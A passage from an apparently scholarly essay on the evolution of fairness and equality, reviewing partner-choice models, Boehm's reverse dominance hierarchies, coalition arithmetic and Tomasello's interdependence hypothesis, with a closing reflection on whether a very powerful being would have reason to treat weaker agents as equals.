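*Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) reports an experiment on dividing money, along with simulations and a mathematical model. Partner choice produced fairness only when individuals had equal outside options, a conclusion that sounds less favourable to the weak. In earlier experiments, people who competed to be chosen had become either too generous or too selfish for an equal split.

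The two results are compatible. In the model of strong and weak individuals, outside options become more equal as individuals lose less by waiting. If half the population is weak, the equations give strong individuals an average of 0.55 and weak ones 0.45 when δ is 0.9, and 0.505 and 0.495 when δ is 0.99. The strong end up sharing equally because their strength gets them almost nothing extra elsewhere.

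Productivity is different, because a productive individual remains valuable to everyone. In Debove, Baumard and André (2017), *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, some individuals produced twice as much as others. When individuals could easily change partners, the more productive member of a mixed pair ended up with 66% of the total and the less productive one with 33%, in line with what each had put in. Debove and colleagues count this as fair, and many people would agree. But if the same rule held for a partner who produced 99 times as much, the other would get 1%. Partner choice therefore does much less for someone who has little to contribute than for a weak individual whose work is as good as anyone's.

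### Does fairness follow bargaining power?

People's judgements of fairness do not always match what a market for partners would produce. In *Dividing the Pleistocene pie*, a review of a book by Baumard, Birch and Witteveen imagine five hunters after a deer. Four chase it for hours until it is exhausted, and the fifth kills it with a spear. Many people can run but few can throw a spear well, so the spear-thrower has more offers from other hunting parties and can demand much more of the meat. Baumard's theory seems to imply that we should find this fair, yet most of us would probably say that the runners deserve a share that reflects their effort.

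Baumard answers that fairness follows long-run bargaining power. A shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm makes money that week but loses customers later. Birch and Witteveen reply that nothing in their example suggests the spear-thrower's advantage is temporary. Spear-throwers may be permanently scarce, and learning that they are does not seem to change our judgement much. Birch and Witteveen allow that people may have evolved a "market sense" that influences judgements of fairness, but think something else must contribute too. Their evidence is an intuition about one case, though it is hard to see how Baumard's theory would explain that intuition away.

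Guala raises a historical objection to Baumard and colleagues in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms* (2013). Egalitarianism has followed a U-shaped curve, with fairness norms common in small foraging societies, much less common in later ones, and common again in large modern democracies. Guala argues that Baumard and colleagues can explain the two ends of the curve but not the middle, while a general theory of bargaining power can explain the whole curve and include mutual benefit as a special case. People can gain bargaining power from land, weapons or inherited rank as well as from effort and talent.

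Debove and colleagues have a partial answer, because their model produces unequal shares when changing partners is hard. They speculate that this could help explain despotism and slavery in farming and herding societies. A serf who may not leave the estate, for example, has a δ close to zero. However, accepting this explanation means conceding a good deal to Guala, because whoever made it hard to leave needed some form of power other than being a good partner.

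In a recent model, fair-minded people have a different advantage because they are hard to bully. *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (Torsell 2026) compares selfish bargainers with bargainers who dislike inequality. Pairs play the demand game from the models of unfair conventions, demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units out of ten, with fallbacks of zero. A fair-minded player values an outcome at the amount she receives minus a fraction of the difference between the two shares. In Torsell's example the fraction is a quarter, so receiving 2.5 while her partner receives 7.5 is worth 1.25 to her.

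Suppose a player believes her partner will demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish player should settle for 2.5 if she thinks the chance of the higher demand is above one half, while a fair-minded player should hold out for 5 until that chance exceeds about 71%. A fair-minded player is also slower to demand 7.5 herself. Torsell had pairs play repeatedly and learn from each other's past demands. Their success depended on how quickly they agreed and what division they agreed on. Fair-minded players earned more than selfish ones on the whole, and in the evolutionary model they took over any population that started with some of them.

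In Torsell's game, a failed bargain leaves both players with nothing, so refusing hurts both equally. If one player had a good enough fallback, like the forager who could get six kilos alone, refusing would hurt only the other player. The model therefore helps to explain how a preference for equality could spread among peers, but not why the strong would acquire one towards people they can do without.

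### Free choice between rich and poor

Experiments on partner choice often give everyone the same resources, but Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) gave their 336 participants unequal ones in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*. Each group of eight played 24 rounds of the public goods game in pairs, and each pair again split the pot equally. Players had endowments of 75 or 25 units a round and productivities of 1.7 or 1.3. In half the groups, everyone met every type of partner equally often. In the others, players ranked the types of partner they wanted, and the computer used the rankings to form pairs.

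Rich, productive players were the first choice 65% of the time. They preferred each other, and spent 73% of their rounds with their own type. Poor, unproductive players also spent most of their rounds (67%) together, though they asked for this only 17% of the time. Cooperation was steadier under free choice than with assigned partners, and total earnings did not clearly differ, but earnings were distributed much less equally. The rich, productive type received 52% of all earnings under free choice and 34% with assigned partners, while the poor, unproductive type received 9% and 20%. The Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.44 under free choice and 0.24 with assigned partners.

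The poor players arguably had no chance to bargain, since they could not offer a rich partner more than half the pot, and players knew each other's types but not how individuals had behaved before. But better terms would not have helped them much. If everyone contributes everything, two rich, productive players get 127.5 units each, two poor, unproductive players get 32.5 each, and a mixed pair get 80 each. A rich player therefore loses 47.5 units by joining a poor one. If the poor player made up that loss, he would be left with 32.5, the same as he could have earned with his own type. A mixed pair earns no more in total than the two players would earn with partners of their own types, so there is no surplus to bargain over.

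The main difference from the model in which the strong share equally is that the strong in the experiment have better partners available than the weak, and they leave the weak to join them.

In *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice*, Snijder, Stallen and Gross (2024) found the same segregation among 500 participants. They also calculated that forcing unequal players to pair up would reduce inequality, but would also reduce cooperation and total earnings. Participants with no stake in the outcome still tended to favour mixed pairs, while players with high endowments and high productivity preferred pairings that benefited themselves.

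People consider more than wealth when they can see how a partner behaves. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) asked people to choose between a rich, stingy partner and a poor, fair one. Participants tended to choose the fair one, especially when wealth was likely to change. A good reputation can therefore make up for some poverty, but it may not make up for a great deal. *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones, unless wealth is highly unequal* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the preference for generosity was weaker when potential partners differed more in wealth. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* found a limit among children too, as its title indicates.

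### Followers who dominate their leaders

Leaving works only against someone who wants you to stay, while the threat to attack works against anyone you can hurt, even if he doesn't need you. Hobbes noticed that the weak can kill the strong by joining together, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm based a theory of political equality on this.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), Boehm argued that small societies stay equal through a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the other members act together to dominate anyone who tries to rise above them. In an ordinary dominance hierarchy, such as that of chimpanzees, a few strong individuals dominate the rest. People in these small societies may want to dominate others as much as anyone does, but they also hate being dominated, so they accept equality as the best they can safely get.

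Boehm surveyed reports on 48 small-scale societies around the world and found followers controlling would-be leaders through criticism, ridicule and disobedience. If these failed, the group might desert the leader, depose him, drive him out or kill him. Richard Lee found that among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a successful hunter had to speak of his kill as small and worthless, and others joined in insulting it. One man explained to Lee that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat begins to think of himself as a chief. Lee also described how the community killed /Twi, a man who had killed other people. They ambushed him and shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, men and women stabbed his body with spears. Because everyone shared the responsibility, it was hard to take revenge on any one killer.

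These cases involve blame, which the bargaining models lacked. The !Kung condemned a boastful hunter and expected others to condemn him too, which makes their rule a norm. Boehm thought this shared disapproval of bossiness held the coalition together.

Weapons probably made such coalitions much more effective. James Woodburn, in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), reported that every Hadza man in Tanzania had a bow and poisoned arrows, and that the Hadza recognised the danger of being shot while asleep or alone in the bush. Strength gives little protection against such an attack. Richard Wrangham, in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), considered language more important, because it lets people test each other's loyalties and plan an attack that puts none of them at much risk. Chimpanzees sometimes combine to overthrow a dominant male, but another male usually takes his place.

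### How many it takes

A simple calculation shows how weapons and planning affect the size of coalition that the weak need. Suppose a bully is as strong as *S* ordinary people. If *n* people could combine their strength perfectly, they would outmatch him once *n* was greater than *S*. In practice, they get in each other's way, argue about the plan and wait for one another. Suppose each member loses a fraction *c* of her strength for every other member she must coordinate with. The coalition's strength is then

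*n*(1 − *c*(*n* − 1)).

The table gives the smallest coalition that is stronger than the bully.

| Bully's strength *S* | No coordination cost | *c* = 1% | *c* = 2% | *c* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | impossible |
| 20 | 21 | 28 | impossible | impossible |

Coordination losses hardly matter against a bully twice as strong as everyone else, but they can decide the outcome against one ten times as strong. Beyond a certain size, each new member adds more confusion than strength, so a coalition's strength peaks at roughly 1/(4*c*), where *c* is the coordination loss. That is about 5 people's worth when *c* is 5% and about 13 when it is 2%. No coalition can defeat a bully stronger than that unless its members find a better way to organise. Real groups do this, for instance, by appointing officers so that not everyone has to coordinate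 with everyone else, but the officers may then become a threat themselves.

Poisoned arrows lower *S* because they are about as deadly whoever shoots them, while armour that only one man can afford raises it. Language lowers *c*. Large coalitions also have more trouble keeping their plans secret. If each member has a 5% chance of warning the bully, a plot of three people stays secret 86% of the time, and a plot of fourteen just under half the time.

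A coalition that could win may still not form. Suppose a bully takes 12 meals a year from each person and will injure one attacker, chosen at random, before he loses. If an injury costs the victim 60 meals, each member of a coalition of three risks an average of 20 meals to save 12. In a coalition of six, each risks only 10. Three people can therefore beat a bully of strength 2, but joining is worthwhile only if there are at least six, assuming they look only one year ahead. If attacking from a distance cuts the chance of an injury to a quarter, each member of a coalition of three risks only 5 meals, so joining becomes worthwhile.

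Even then, a person who stays at home saves her 12 meals without risking anything, as long as enough others go. If everyone reasons like this, nobody goes. The group needs to punish staying at home, for example with contempt for cowards, or give people some other reason to join.

### Why bystanders might intervene

Sergey Gavrilets offered one such reason in *On the Evolutionary Origins of the Egalitarian Syndrome* (2012). In his model, group members differ in fighting ability, the strong take resources from the weak, and bystanders can step in on the victim's side. Gavrilets showed that, under fairly general conditions, every member of the group benefits when someone stops a transfer from a weaker member to a stronger one, especially in small groups. This is because selection depends on reproductive success relative to others, so a bystander can lose when the bully gains.

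Suppose three group members have 2, 2 and 4 units of food, and their shares of the next generation are proportional to the squares of these amounts. The squares are 4, 4 and 16, so the first member's share is 4/24, or about 17%. If the third member takes one unit from the second, the amounts become 2, 1 and 5, and the first member's share falls to 4/30, or about 13%. She loses a fifth of her reproductive success even though she still has two units of food. If shares were proportional to food itself, the theft would not change her share.

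In Gavrilets's simulations, an inherited tendency to help victims could spread and greatly reduce inequality, but only if coalitions were very effective against bullies, which fits the calculation above. Debove and colleagues point out that this explanation relies on intense competition between individuals, while theirs relies on intense cooperation. In Gavrilets's model, natural selection favors bystanders who help the victim because doing so keeps a rival down, although Gavrilets thought that real compassion could develop from this.

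*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) presents an earlier model of how alliances grow. Individuals who noticed a conflict could join either side, and they remembered who had helped them. Alliances tended to appear suddenly once groups were large enough, members noticed enough of each other's conflicts, and loyalties faded slowly enough. If children inherited their parents' allies, a single alliance of the entire group could emerge within several generations. This suggests that a small change in communication or memory could turn a hierarchy into something like Boehm's society. Presumably, someone strong could also reverse the change by keeping potential allies from finding out about each other's grievances.

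### Objections to Boehm

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten, commenting on Boehm's theory in 1994, questioned whether coalitions are what keep groups equal. Each person may instead resist being outdone, watch closely that nobody takes too much, and demand their own share. If everyone does this, the group stays equal without anyone organising it. Much of the evidence, such as mockery and constant requests for meat, fits both explanations, though the killing of /Twi fits Boehm's better. The difference matters when power is unequal, because a coalition might restrain someone too strong for any individual to resist.

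The effects of coalitions and exit are also hard to separate in this evidence. Desertion is one of the sanctions in Boehm's survey, and mobile foragers can leave to join relatives elsewhere. Woodburn traced equality among the Hadza to several conditions together, including free movement, direct access to food and access to weapons. Boehm collected cases in which followers controlled their leaders, so his survey is better evidence that followers can do this than of how often they succeed.

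A third dispute is about how equal early human societies were. Boehm inferred from living and recently observed foragers that humans had lived as equals for many thousands of years, long enough to influence the evolution of morality. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki, in *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (2022), argue that mobile, egalitarian bands are a poor guide to that period. Some ancient foragers had rich, dependable food supplies and may have lived in large, settled and unequal societies. If they are right, reverse dominance was one arrangement among several, and the evolutionary part of Boehm's theory loses much of its support. People today can still restrain a bully by acting together, whatever ancient societies were like.

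Boehm's coalitions also protect mainly their own members. A group that can safely kill a bully can do the same to a heretic or an unpopular neighbour, and Wrangham argues that men in such groups used this power to control everyone else. Among the foraging peoples of the Pacific Northwest Coast, chiefs depended on followers, who could leave them for rivals. These peoples also kept slaves, many of them captives from other groups, who had no allies in the village and nowhere to escape to.

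## Joint work and the idea of an equal partner

A strong hunter may hand over half the meat because his partner could leave or the rest of the camp could turn on him. Neither threat explains why he might think his partner deserves half, or why he would apologise after taking more. The !Kung condemned boastful hunters as well as restraining them, and a man who partly agrees with his critics behaves differently from one who only fears them. Michael Tomasello tries to explain that agreement with the interdependence hypothesis, according to which people came to see each other as equals, and to feel that they owed each other something, by working together on tasks they could not manage alone.

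### Needing a partner and caring about one

*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) begins its account with a change in how early humans got food. About two million years ago, as the genus *Homo* was emerging, the climate became cooler and drier, and ground-living monkeys began to compete with early humans for plants. Early humans could have responded by scavenging large carcasses, which took several people because other carnivores wanted the meat too. Eventually they became obligate collaborative foragers, meaning they had to work together to get enough to eat. Their situation was more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who hogged the carcass would have had trouble finding partners.

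An individual who cannot eat without a partner has a stake in that partner's survival. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, compare this stake to the one animals have in their relatives' survival. In both cases, natural selection can favour helping up to a point, but individuals also have some temptation to let others do it. If caring about partners benefits individuals often enough, those who care will leave more offspring, even if they never calculate the benefit.

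This part of the hypothesis is mostly reconstruction, because nobody can observe how early humans divided a carcass. Tomasello and colleagues use living great apes as rough stand-ins for the last ancestor that humans shared with them, and young children as stand-ins for humans who have not yet absorbed their culture's norms. Living foragers are of limited help because much of their foraging is only loosely collaborative. Tomasello and colleagues attribute this to bows and other projectile weapons, which let one person do what once took several. That is plausible, but it leaves the theory without a living example of the foraging it describes.

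### Goals, roles and standards

Someone can need a partner and care about him without seeing him as an equal, just as a shepherd needs his dog and may be fond of it. Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, uses the joint goal to explain how people who need each other come to see each other as equals. Two people have a joint goal when each intends that they do something together and both know this. A joint goal creates roles, such as driving the deer and spearing it, and each role has a standard that applies to whoever fills it. Whoever drives the deer, for example, must not wander off halfway.

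Tomasello argues that people who work like this come to recognise self-other equivalence, the idea that oneself and one's partner are interchangeable in the task and so have equal standing. His grounds are that both partners equally cause the result, that they could swap roles if necessary, and that the standard for each role applies to anyone who fills it. He takes the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and treats it as something people understand rather than a motive. Someone who understands it may still want, or even take, more than half, but will not believe he deserves it.

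The evidence for joint goals and roles comes mostly from comparisons between children and chimpanzees. When an adult stopped partway through a shared activity, 18-month-old infants pointed or beckoned to get the adult going again. In a later experiment, infants did so even when they knew they could finish alone. Chimpanzees never tried to re-engage a partner who had stopped. *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality* (Tomasello, 2019) also describes a game with two roles. Three-year-olds who had already played one role were better at the other than children who had not, but the same experience did not help chimpanzees.

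So children keep track of both roles, but that doesn't show they think both players have equal standing. Tomasello bases that claim mainly on how children divide rewards.

Chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, and some observers see roles in these hunts too. In one of the 32 commentaries published with Tomasello's article, Angelica Kaufmann cites reports of drivers, blockers and ambushers, and of hunters who receive more meat when they take greater risks. Tomasello replies that one can also describe the streams and soil of an ecosystem as playing roles, though they aren't aware of it. He adds that human hunters lend each other weapons, clear trails and carry each other's children, and that nobody has reported chimpanzees helping one another during a hunt.

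### Dividing the reward

Several experiments use a board that holds food just out of reach and moves only if two individuals pull at the same time. When each animal had its own pile of food in front of it, pairs of chimpanzees often worked together successfully. When all the food lay in the middle, the dominant chimpanzee often took everything, the other lost interest in pulling, and the pair stopped cooperating. Warneken and colleagues gave pairs of three-year-olds the same task in 2011. Tomasello reports that the children divided the food more or less equally on nearly every trial and could keep cooperating indefinitely.

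Hamann and colleagues, also in 2011, tested whether joint work itself led children to share equally. They rigged the apparatus so that one child got three rewards and the other got one. In one condition the children had pulled together, in another each had pulled separately, and in a third the rewards were within reach from the start. Melis, Floedl and Tomasello (2015) summarise the results in *Non-Egalitarian Allocations among Preschool Peers in a Face-to-Face Bargaining Task*. Three-year-olds shared equally in about 75% of trials after pulling together, but they did not share equally after working separately or when no work was needed.

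Both children had also worked in the separate-work condition, so if they had only been rewarding effort, they should have shared there as well. Generosity doesn't explain the result either, since the lucky child typically gave up only one reward, which left each child with two. In an older experiment where the children hadn't worked for the food, children aged three to five received ten pieces while a partner got one. The children with ten pieces gave away 1.5 on average.

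In a similar experiment, chimpanzees did not let a partner take food very often, and it made little difference whether the two had worked together. *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders* reports a test with groups of three, in which the animal that got the food could share with either a helper or a bystander. Helpers had no advantage, and the animals closest when the food arrived got the most. Bonobos may be somewhat more generous than other apes, according to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes*, but apparently only when they give up little by sharing.

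The contrast with children may be less sharp than these results suggest. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* notes that chimpanzees in one of the sharing experiments begged more after working together and got more food as a result, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chimpanzees beg mainly from animals they are close to, so pairs that an experimenter puts together may share less than friends would.

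The evidence from children is also uncertain. In an experiment from *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, 36 children divided nine stickers between themselves and a puppet while the puppet was away. Children in the collaborative condition kept 5.4 stickers on average and those in the individual condition kept 5.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the collaborators kept significantly more than half. Three-year-olds may therefore share equally partly because their partner is there to see it. If so, joint work would do less for a partner who cannot watch or complain. However, an absent puppet is a poor substitute for another child, so the result may not apply to sharing between children.

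Children can also be even-handed when they haven't produced anything together. *Chimpanzees monopolize and children take turns in a limited resource problem* describes an experiment in which both members of a pair needed the same tool to reach a reward. Children took turns with it, while in most pairs of chimpanzees one animal kept it. Perhaps children's preference for equality is broader than Tomasello's account implies, or perhaps they treated taking turns as a joint task in itself.

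Most of the children in this research came from Western, industrialised societies. Tomasello accepts that he cannot claim his account of child development holds for the whole species without comparable data from elsewhere. Toddlers in many small-scale societies are shy with adults, which makes them hard to test.

### Joint commitment and the sense of "ought"

Equal standing might explain why a partner deserves half the reward. Tomasello explains why people feel bound to finish the job with the idea of joint commitment, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert developed. On her account, two people are jointly committed once each has openly expressed a readiness to commit them both, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each then has the standing to demand that the other do his part, and to rebuke him if he doesn't. Tomasello adds that a person who lets her partner down judges herself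 as the two of them together would judge her, so she agrees that she deserves the rebuke and feels guilty. In his view, the sense of obligation is this pressure from "we" on "me", which she has come to apply to herself.

Three-year-olds behave as if they understand such commitments. In one experiment, an adult proposed a game, and the child agreed but then left for a more enjoyable one. Most three-year-olds acknowledged that they were leaving. Some asked permission or apologised, and others announced that they were going or looked anxiously at the adult first. Two-year-olds did not, nor did children who had been playing with the adult without any agreement. In other experiments, three-year-olds who had made a joint commitment were more likely to refuse a bribe to abandon their partner. They also protested when a partner failed to do his part, unless he didn't know how, and they did so in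 general terms, such as "One must pull on the rope."

Tomasello doubts that repeated exchanges of favours alone could produce this attitude. Young children do return favours, but when they fail to, they typically don't apologise or make excuses. Similarly, a player who follows Trigger doesn't accuse a cheat of anything.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that Tomasello faces a hard choice between two accounts of acting together. Suppose several strangers form a chain into the water to save a child. On Michael Bratman's account, they can do this without feeling obliged, as long as they all want to save the child and each expects the others to follow the plan. On Gilbert's account, they have obligations to each other, but only because acting together already involves a joint commitment. Bratman's account therefore gives Tomasello no source of obligation, while Gilbert's assumes what Tomasello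 wants to explain.

Tomasello answers that obligation comes in degrees. In an experiment modelled on the stag hunt, an adult looked excitedly at a child and then at a large reward that they could get only together. Neither had proposed cooperating, but children often scolded the adult for slacking. In another experiment, children showed a stronger sense of obligation after an explicit agreement than after an implicit one. These results show that commitments can be weak or strong among children who already have the idea of a commitment. They offer little help with Pettit's question of how creatures without that idea acquired it.

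### From partners to groups

The second half of the hypothesis extends the account from pairs to societies. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera place the change about 150,000 years ago, when humans began to form distinct cultural groups. Members now depended on people they hardly knew and came to treat the group's survival as one large joint task. Standards that had applied to anyone in a particular role, such as driving the deer, became norms for everyone in the group. The order of events is again conjecture. Tomasello acknowledges that he has not shown that people must play roles in small tasks before they can play them in a society, although children do seem to manage the small tasks first.

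From about the age of three, children begin to enforce their group's rules on others. By five, they can make up rules for a new game together and impose them on newcomers. They also seem to think that members of a group have special obligations to each other. In 2012, Rhodes told three- and four-year-olds about two invented groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected members of a group not to harm each other and thought harming members of the other group was less bad. They did not expect members to be more helpful to their own group, so they were not just assuming that people are nicer to their friends.

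Tomasello argues that obligation extends only as far as the "we" does. He suggests that we might feel sympathy for invading Martians without owing them an apology if we failed to cooperate with them. He allows that some people extend their moral community to all of humanity, or to animals. Melanie Killen and Audun Dahl object that young children judge it wrong to harm outsiders too, and that from about age three they distinguish welfare and fairness from what their group or an adult tells them to do. Rhodes's results are compatible with this, since an act can be less bad and still be wrong. Tomasello replies that people build a moral identity by working out which of several conflicting norms they can endorse. This explains how a person might defy her group, but not why a child would condemn harm to someone outside her "we".

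### Duties to the helpless

Most of us think that parents owe their children care, even though a parent and an infant are about as unequal as two people can be. Julia Marshall and her collaborators described a hungry or injured child to adults and to children aged five to ten in the United States, India, Germany, Japan and Uganda. Participants of every age and culture said that the child's parent has to help, although the parent and child in these stories were not working on anything together.

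Tomasello answers that five-year-olds have already learned what their culture expects of parents. He predicts that two- and three-year-olds would not think parents have special obligations, which gives his account a clear test. Carpendale and Lewis (2020), in *Tomasello's tin man of moral obligation needs a heart*, object more generally that obligation grows from mutual affection and care, not from discovering that others are equals. Tomasello replies that many mammals care devotedly for their young without, as far as anyone knows, feeling obliged to. He describes obligation as "another voice" that evaluates our inclinations, including affection.

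Another problem for Tomasello's evolutionary account is that skills such as joint attention appear years before children do any serious foraging, although he argues that they evolved to help adults find food together. The 2012 explanation was that these skills take time to mature, which Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera concede was inadequate. They combine collaborative foraging with a theory from Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes, in which human mothers often left infants with other carers, and the infants who were best at engaging those carers did best. Some of the skills behind equal partnership may therefore have begun in dealings between helpless infants and the people who cared for them.

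In *Social interdependencies* (2026), van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart propose that both morality and norms began in an unequal relationship, parental care in animals. They use minimal definitions of each. Minimal morality is a felt motivation to help, which a human would describe as an "ought". A bird that brings food back to its nest has this motivation. Minimal normativity is an expectation about how another individual should behave, along with a negative reaction when it behaves otherwise, as when a young animal throws a tantrum at weaning.

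Animals in stable groups then used the same mechanisms in bonds with relatives, mates and friends. Partners in these bonds come to depend on each other, but their interests never match completely, so each has to watch for free riding. Many primates, for instance, are more likely to help an animal that has just groomed them. An animal whose partner gives too little usually avoids it and finds another. Van Schaik and colleagues expect punishment mainly where one partner is stronger and both still gain by staying together. Male cleaner fish punish females who eat a client fish's mucus instead of its parasites, which they can do only because they are bigger. In a pair like this, only the stronger partner can enforce its expectations.

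Some of the disagreement with Tomasello is about the meaning of "obligation". He would not use the word for the urge to feed one's young, because that urge doesn't involve accepting that anyone has a claim. Nor does a monkey's greater willingness to help after grooming show that it feels it ought to help. Van Schaik and colleagues themselves find little evidence that other animals impose norms on a whole group. When a male tries to kill an infant, most of the group usually responds with calls that suggest alarm and protest, but the researchers know of very few other examples.

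The two accounts differ on equality. In the 2026 proposal, a parent or friend can feel a duty to someone much weaker if they have a stake in that individual's welfare. This allows for duties to the weak more readily than Tomasello's account does, though a powerful being with no young, relatives or partners among the weak would lack that stake.

### Joint work between unequals

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, points out that many partners do not meet Tomasello's conditions. A quarterback often can't play lineman, one worker may produce far more than another, and parents don't expect a teenager who cooks dinner to cook as well as they do. People also accept very unequal duties between generals and privates, or employers and employees. Following Edna Ullman-Margalit, he suggests that some norms arise from negotiation between unequals, in which the powerful get most of what they want.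 His possible example is the common view that killing a beggar is worse than letting him starve. The rich have as much reason as anyone to want a strong rule against killing, but a strong duty to help the needy would leave them worse off. Sinnott-Armstrong isn't sure this explanation is right.

Tomasello replies that parties who create a norm have some obligation to uphold it, even if the stronger party later breaks it for selfish reasons. For example, someone who has to break a promise still owes the other person notice. This is reasonable, but it covers only what unequals owe each other once they have a norm. It doesn't explain why the norm's terms favour one side, or why the other side would see them as legitimate.

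The three grounds for self-other equivalence are distinct, and some support equality more strongly than others. If one forager can throw a spear and the other can only track, they cannot swap roles. But each could still see the other as an equal contributor, because neither can bring home a deer alone. The standards for each role also apply to whoever fills it, but this is weak support for equality, since "A servant must obey" applies to anyone who is a servant. The chance of swapping roles is stronger support, because someone who may be the servant tomorrow has a reason to care how people treat servants.

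Suppose the spear-thrower learns to track, so that he can do both jobs and his partner only makes the hunt quicker. The infants called an adult back to a task they could have finished alone, which suggests that humans like doing things together even when they don't have to. But in that experiment the less able party sought out the more able one, so we learn little from it about how the more able party would behave. Adults do play with children as equals. Tomasello notes that young children don't regard adults as equals in general, but that a child and an adult rolling a ball back and forth are equal partners in that game. Their equality depends on the adult's willingness to keep playing.

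The situation changes again if the spear-thrower still needs a tracker but could choose any of ten. All three grounds may still hold during the hunt, but the spear-thrower loses little if this particular tracker leaves in disgust, so he can ignore what he knows about their equal standing. In the experiment with double players, the students who could replace a partner were in a similar position, and many of them turned to extortion.

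Tomasello says that a commitment binds more strongly when the other person is relying on it. Someone who promises an acquaintance to come to a party for thirty people can cancel without much guilt. By the same reasoning, a powerful partner has an especially strong obligation to a weak one who relies on him completely. In the evolutionary story, though, people came to care about meeting their obligations because they needed partners, and therefore a good reputation. The less the powerful partner depends on the weak one, the weaker this pressure is. Peers who need each other have strong obligations and strong pressure to meet them, but in a very unequal partnership, the party with the strongest obligation may have the least to lose by ignoring it.

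Unequal skill within a shared task is a much smaller problem than having no shared task. In one study, children aged 4 to 11 from three cultures differed in how much weight they gave to what each partner had produced when they divided what they had collected together. Joint work therefore doesn't settle whether the better worker should get more. But a slow tracker is still a partner, who can complain if the other lets them down. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose work Tomasello builds on, holds that people can have obligations to each other if they can make demands, accept blame and regulate their own conduct, and recognise these abilities in each other roughly equally. A slow tracker can do all of this as well as a fast one.

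The being that takes the foragers' meat whenever it likes shares no task with them. It has no role to perform well or badly, and it has made no commitment they could hold it to. It may fully understand what the foragers want, but it has never had to work beside one of them as an equal. Greater ability would not give it that experience, but a job it could not do without them might.

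## How dependence leads agents to model one another

What each forager gets depends on what the other does, which depends on what the other wants and believes, so each needs to know the other's mind. A being that can take their meat whenever it likes has little use for knowing what they think.

The stag hunt payoffs given earlier can be used to calculate the value of predicting a partner. A hunter gets 4 points if both hunt deer, 0 if only he does, and 3 if he chases hares. Suppose his partner hunts deer half the time. A hunter who can't tell which days those will be should always chase hares, for 3 points a day. One who can tell will hunt deer on those days and hares on the others, for an average of 3.5. Predicting his partner is therefore worth half a point a day. If he could bring down the deer alone, he would get 4 points whatever his partner did, so the prediction would be worth nothing.

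An agent can sometimes predict what a partner will do from past behavior alone, since a partner who came yesterday will probably come today. But if the partner has heard that the deer crossed the river, he will wait on the far bank, and only someone who tracks his beliefs will know to look there.

Predicting another agent's behavior can be useful even when that agent isn't a partner. A hunter benefits from anticipating what a deer will do, though he doesn't need its cooperation. The ability to understand minds could therefore have evolved through rivalry as well as partnership, and researchers have proposed theories of both kinds.

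### Rivals and partners

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, asked why apes can solve hard problems in laboratories when they seem to have little need to in the wild. The gorillas he watched in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying each other. Humphrey concluded that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes.

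He compared social life to chess, where each move can provoke several replies and a player has to think ahead through all of them. An animal's opponents also belong to its own breeding population, so if outwitting them brings more offspring, each generation will be harder to outwit than the last, until settling a social dispute takes more time than an animal can spare. This part of the paper became a basis for the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates became intelligent largely by outmanoeuvring each other.

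Humphrey's own view was less one-sided. He proposed that creative intellect serves chiefly to hold society together, because young apes need a stable group in which to learn. He also thought the chess comparison left out sympathy, by which he meant a tendency to identify with a partner and partly adopt the partner's goals.

Humphrey's theory predicts that species with more complex societies will be more intelligent. He admitted that wolves and orang-utans looked like exceptions in opposite directions, and that without agreed measures too much of the evidence was anecdotal. Later experiments gave the competitive version of the theory better support. Around 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, one of them hidden from the dominant animal by a barrier. The subordinates went for the hidden piece more often, apparently because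 they considered what their rival could see. Chimpanzees that hunt in groups may do something similar. Tomasello argues that each hunter wants to catch the monkey itself, because the captor gets the most meat, and that it watches the others because their movements affect its chances.

Tomasello thinks humans added a cooperative kind of understanding. Partners with a joint goal attend to the same things, and each knows that the other is attending too, so each must keep two perspectives on one situation in mind. Infants aged 18 months often tickled an adult's arm after the adult tickled theirs, but chimpanzees did not reverse roles in this way. In another experiment, one of two three-year-olds working together got a reward early. Most of these children kept working until their partner had one too, and children helped more often in this situation than when a partner asked for help outside a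 joint task. Chimpanzees in the same position left as soon as they had their own reward.

The chimpanzees that left may have understood that their partner wanted a reward but not cared, so the second experiment is better evidence about motives than about understanding. The two theories are also compatible, since apes could have learned to track each other as rivals long before humans did so as partners. But they have different implications for a very powerful agent. Such an agent would still have a competitive reason to predict anyone who could get in its way, but it might never need to see a task from a partner's side as well as its own.

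### Virtual bargaining

People who can model each other can also each work out what they would all agree to if they could discuss the matter. Each person then acts on that agreement, expecting the others to reach the same answer. The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater call this virtual bargaining.

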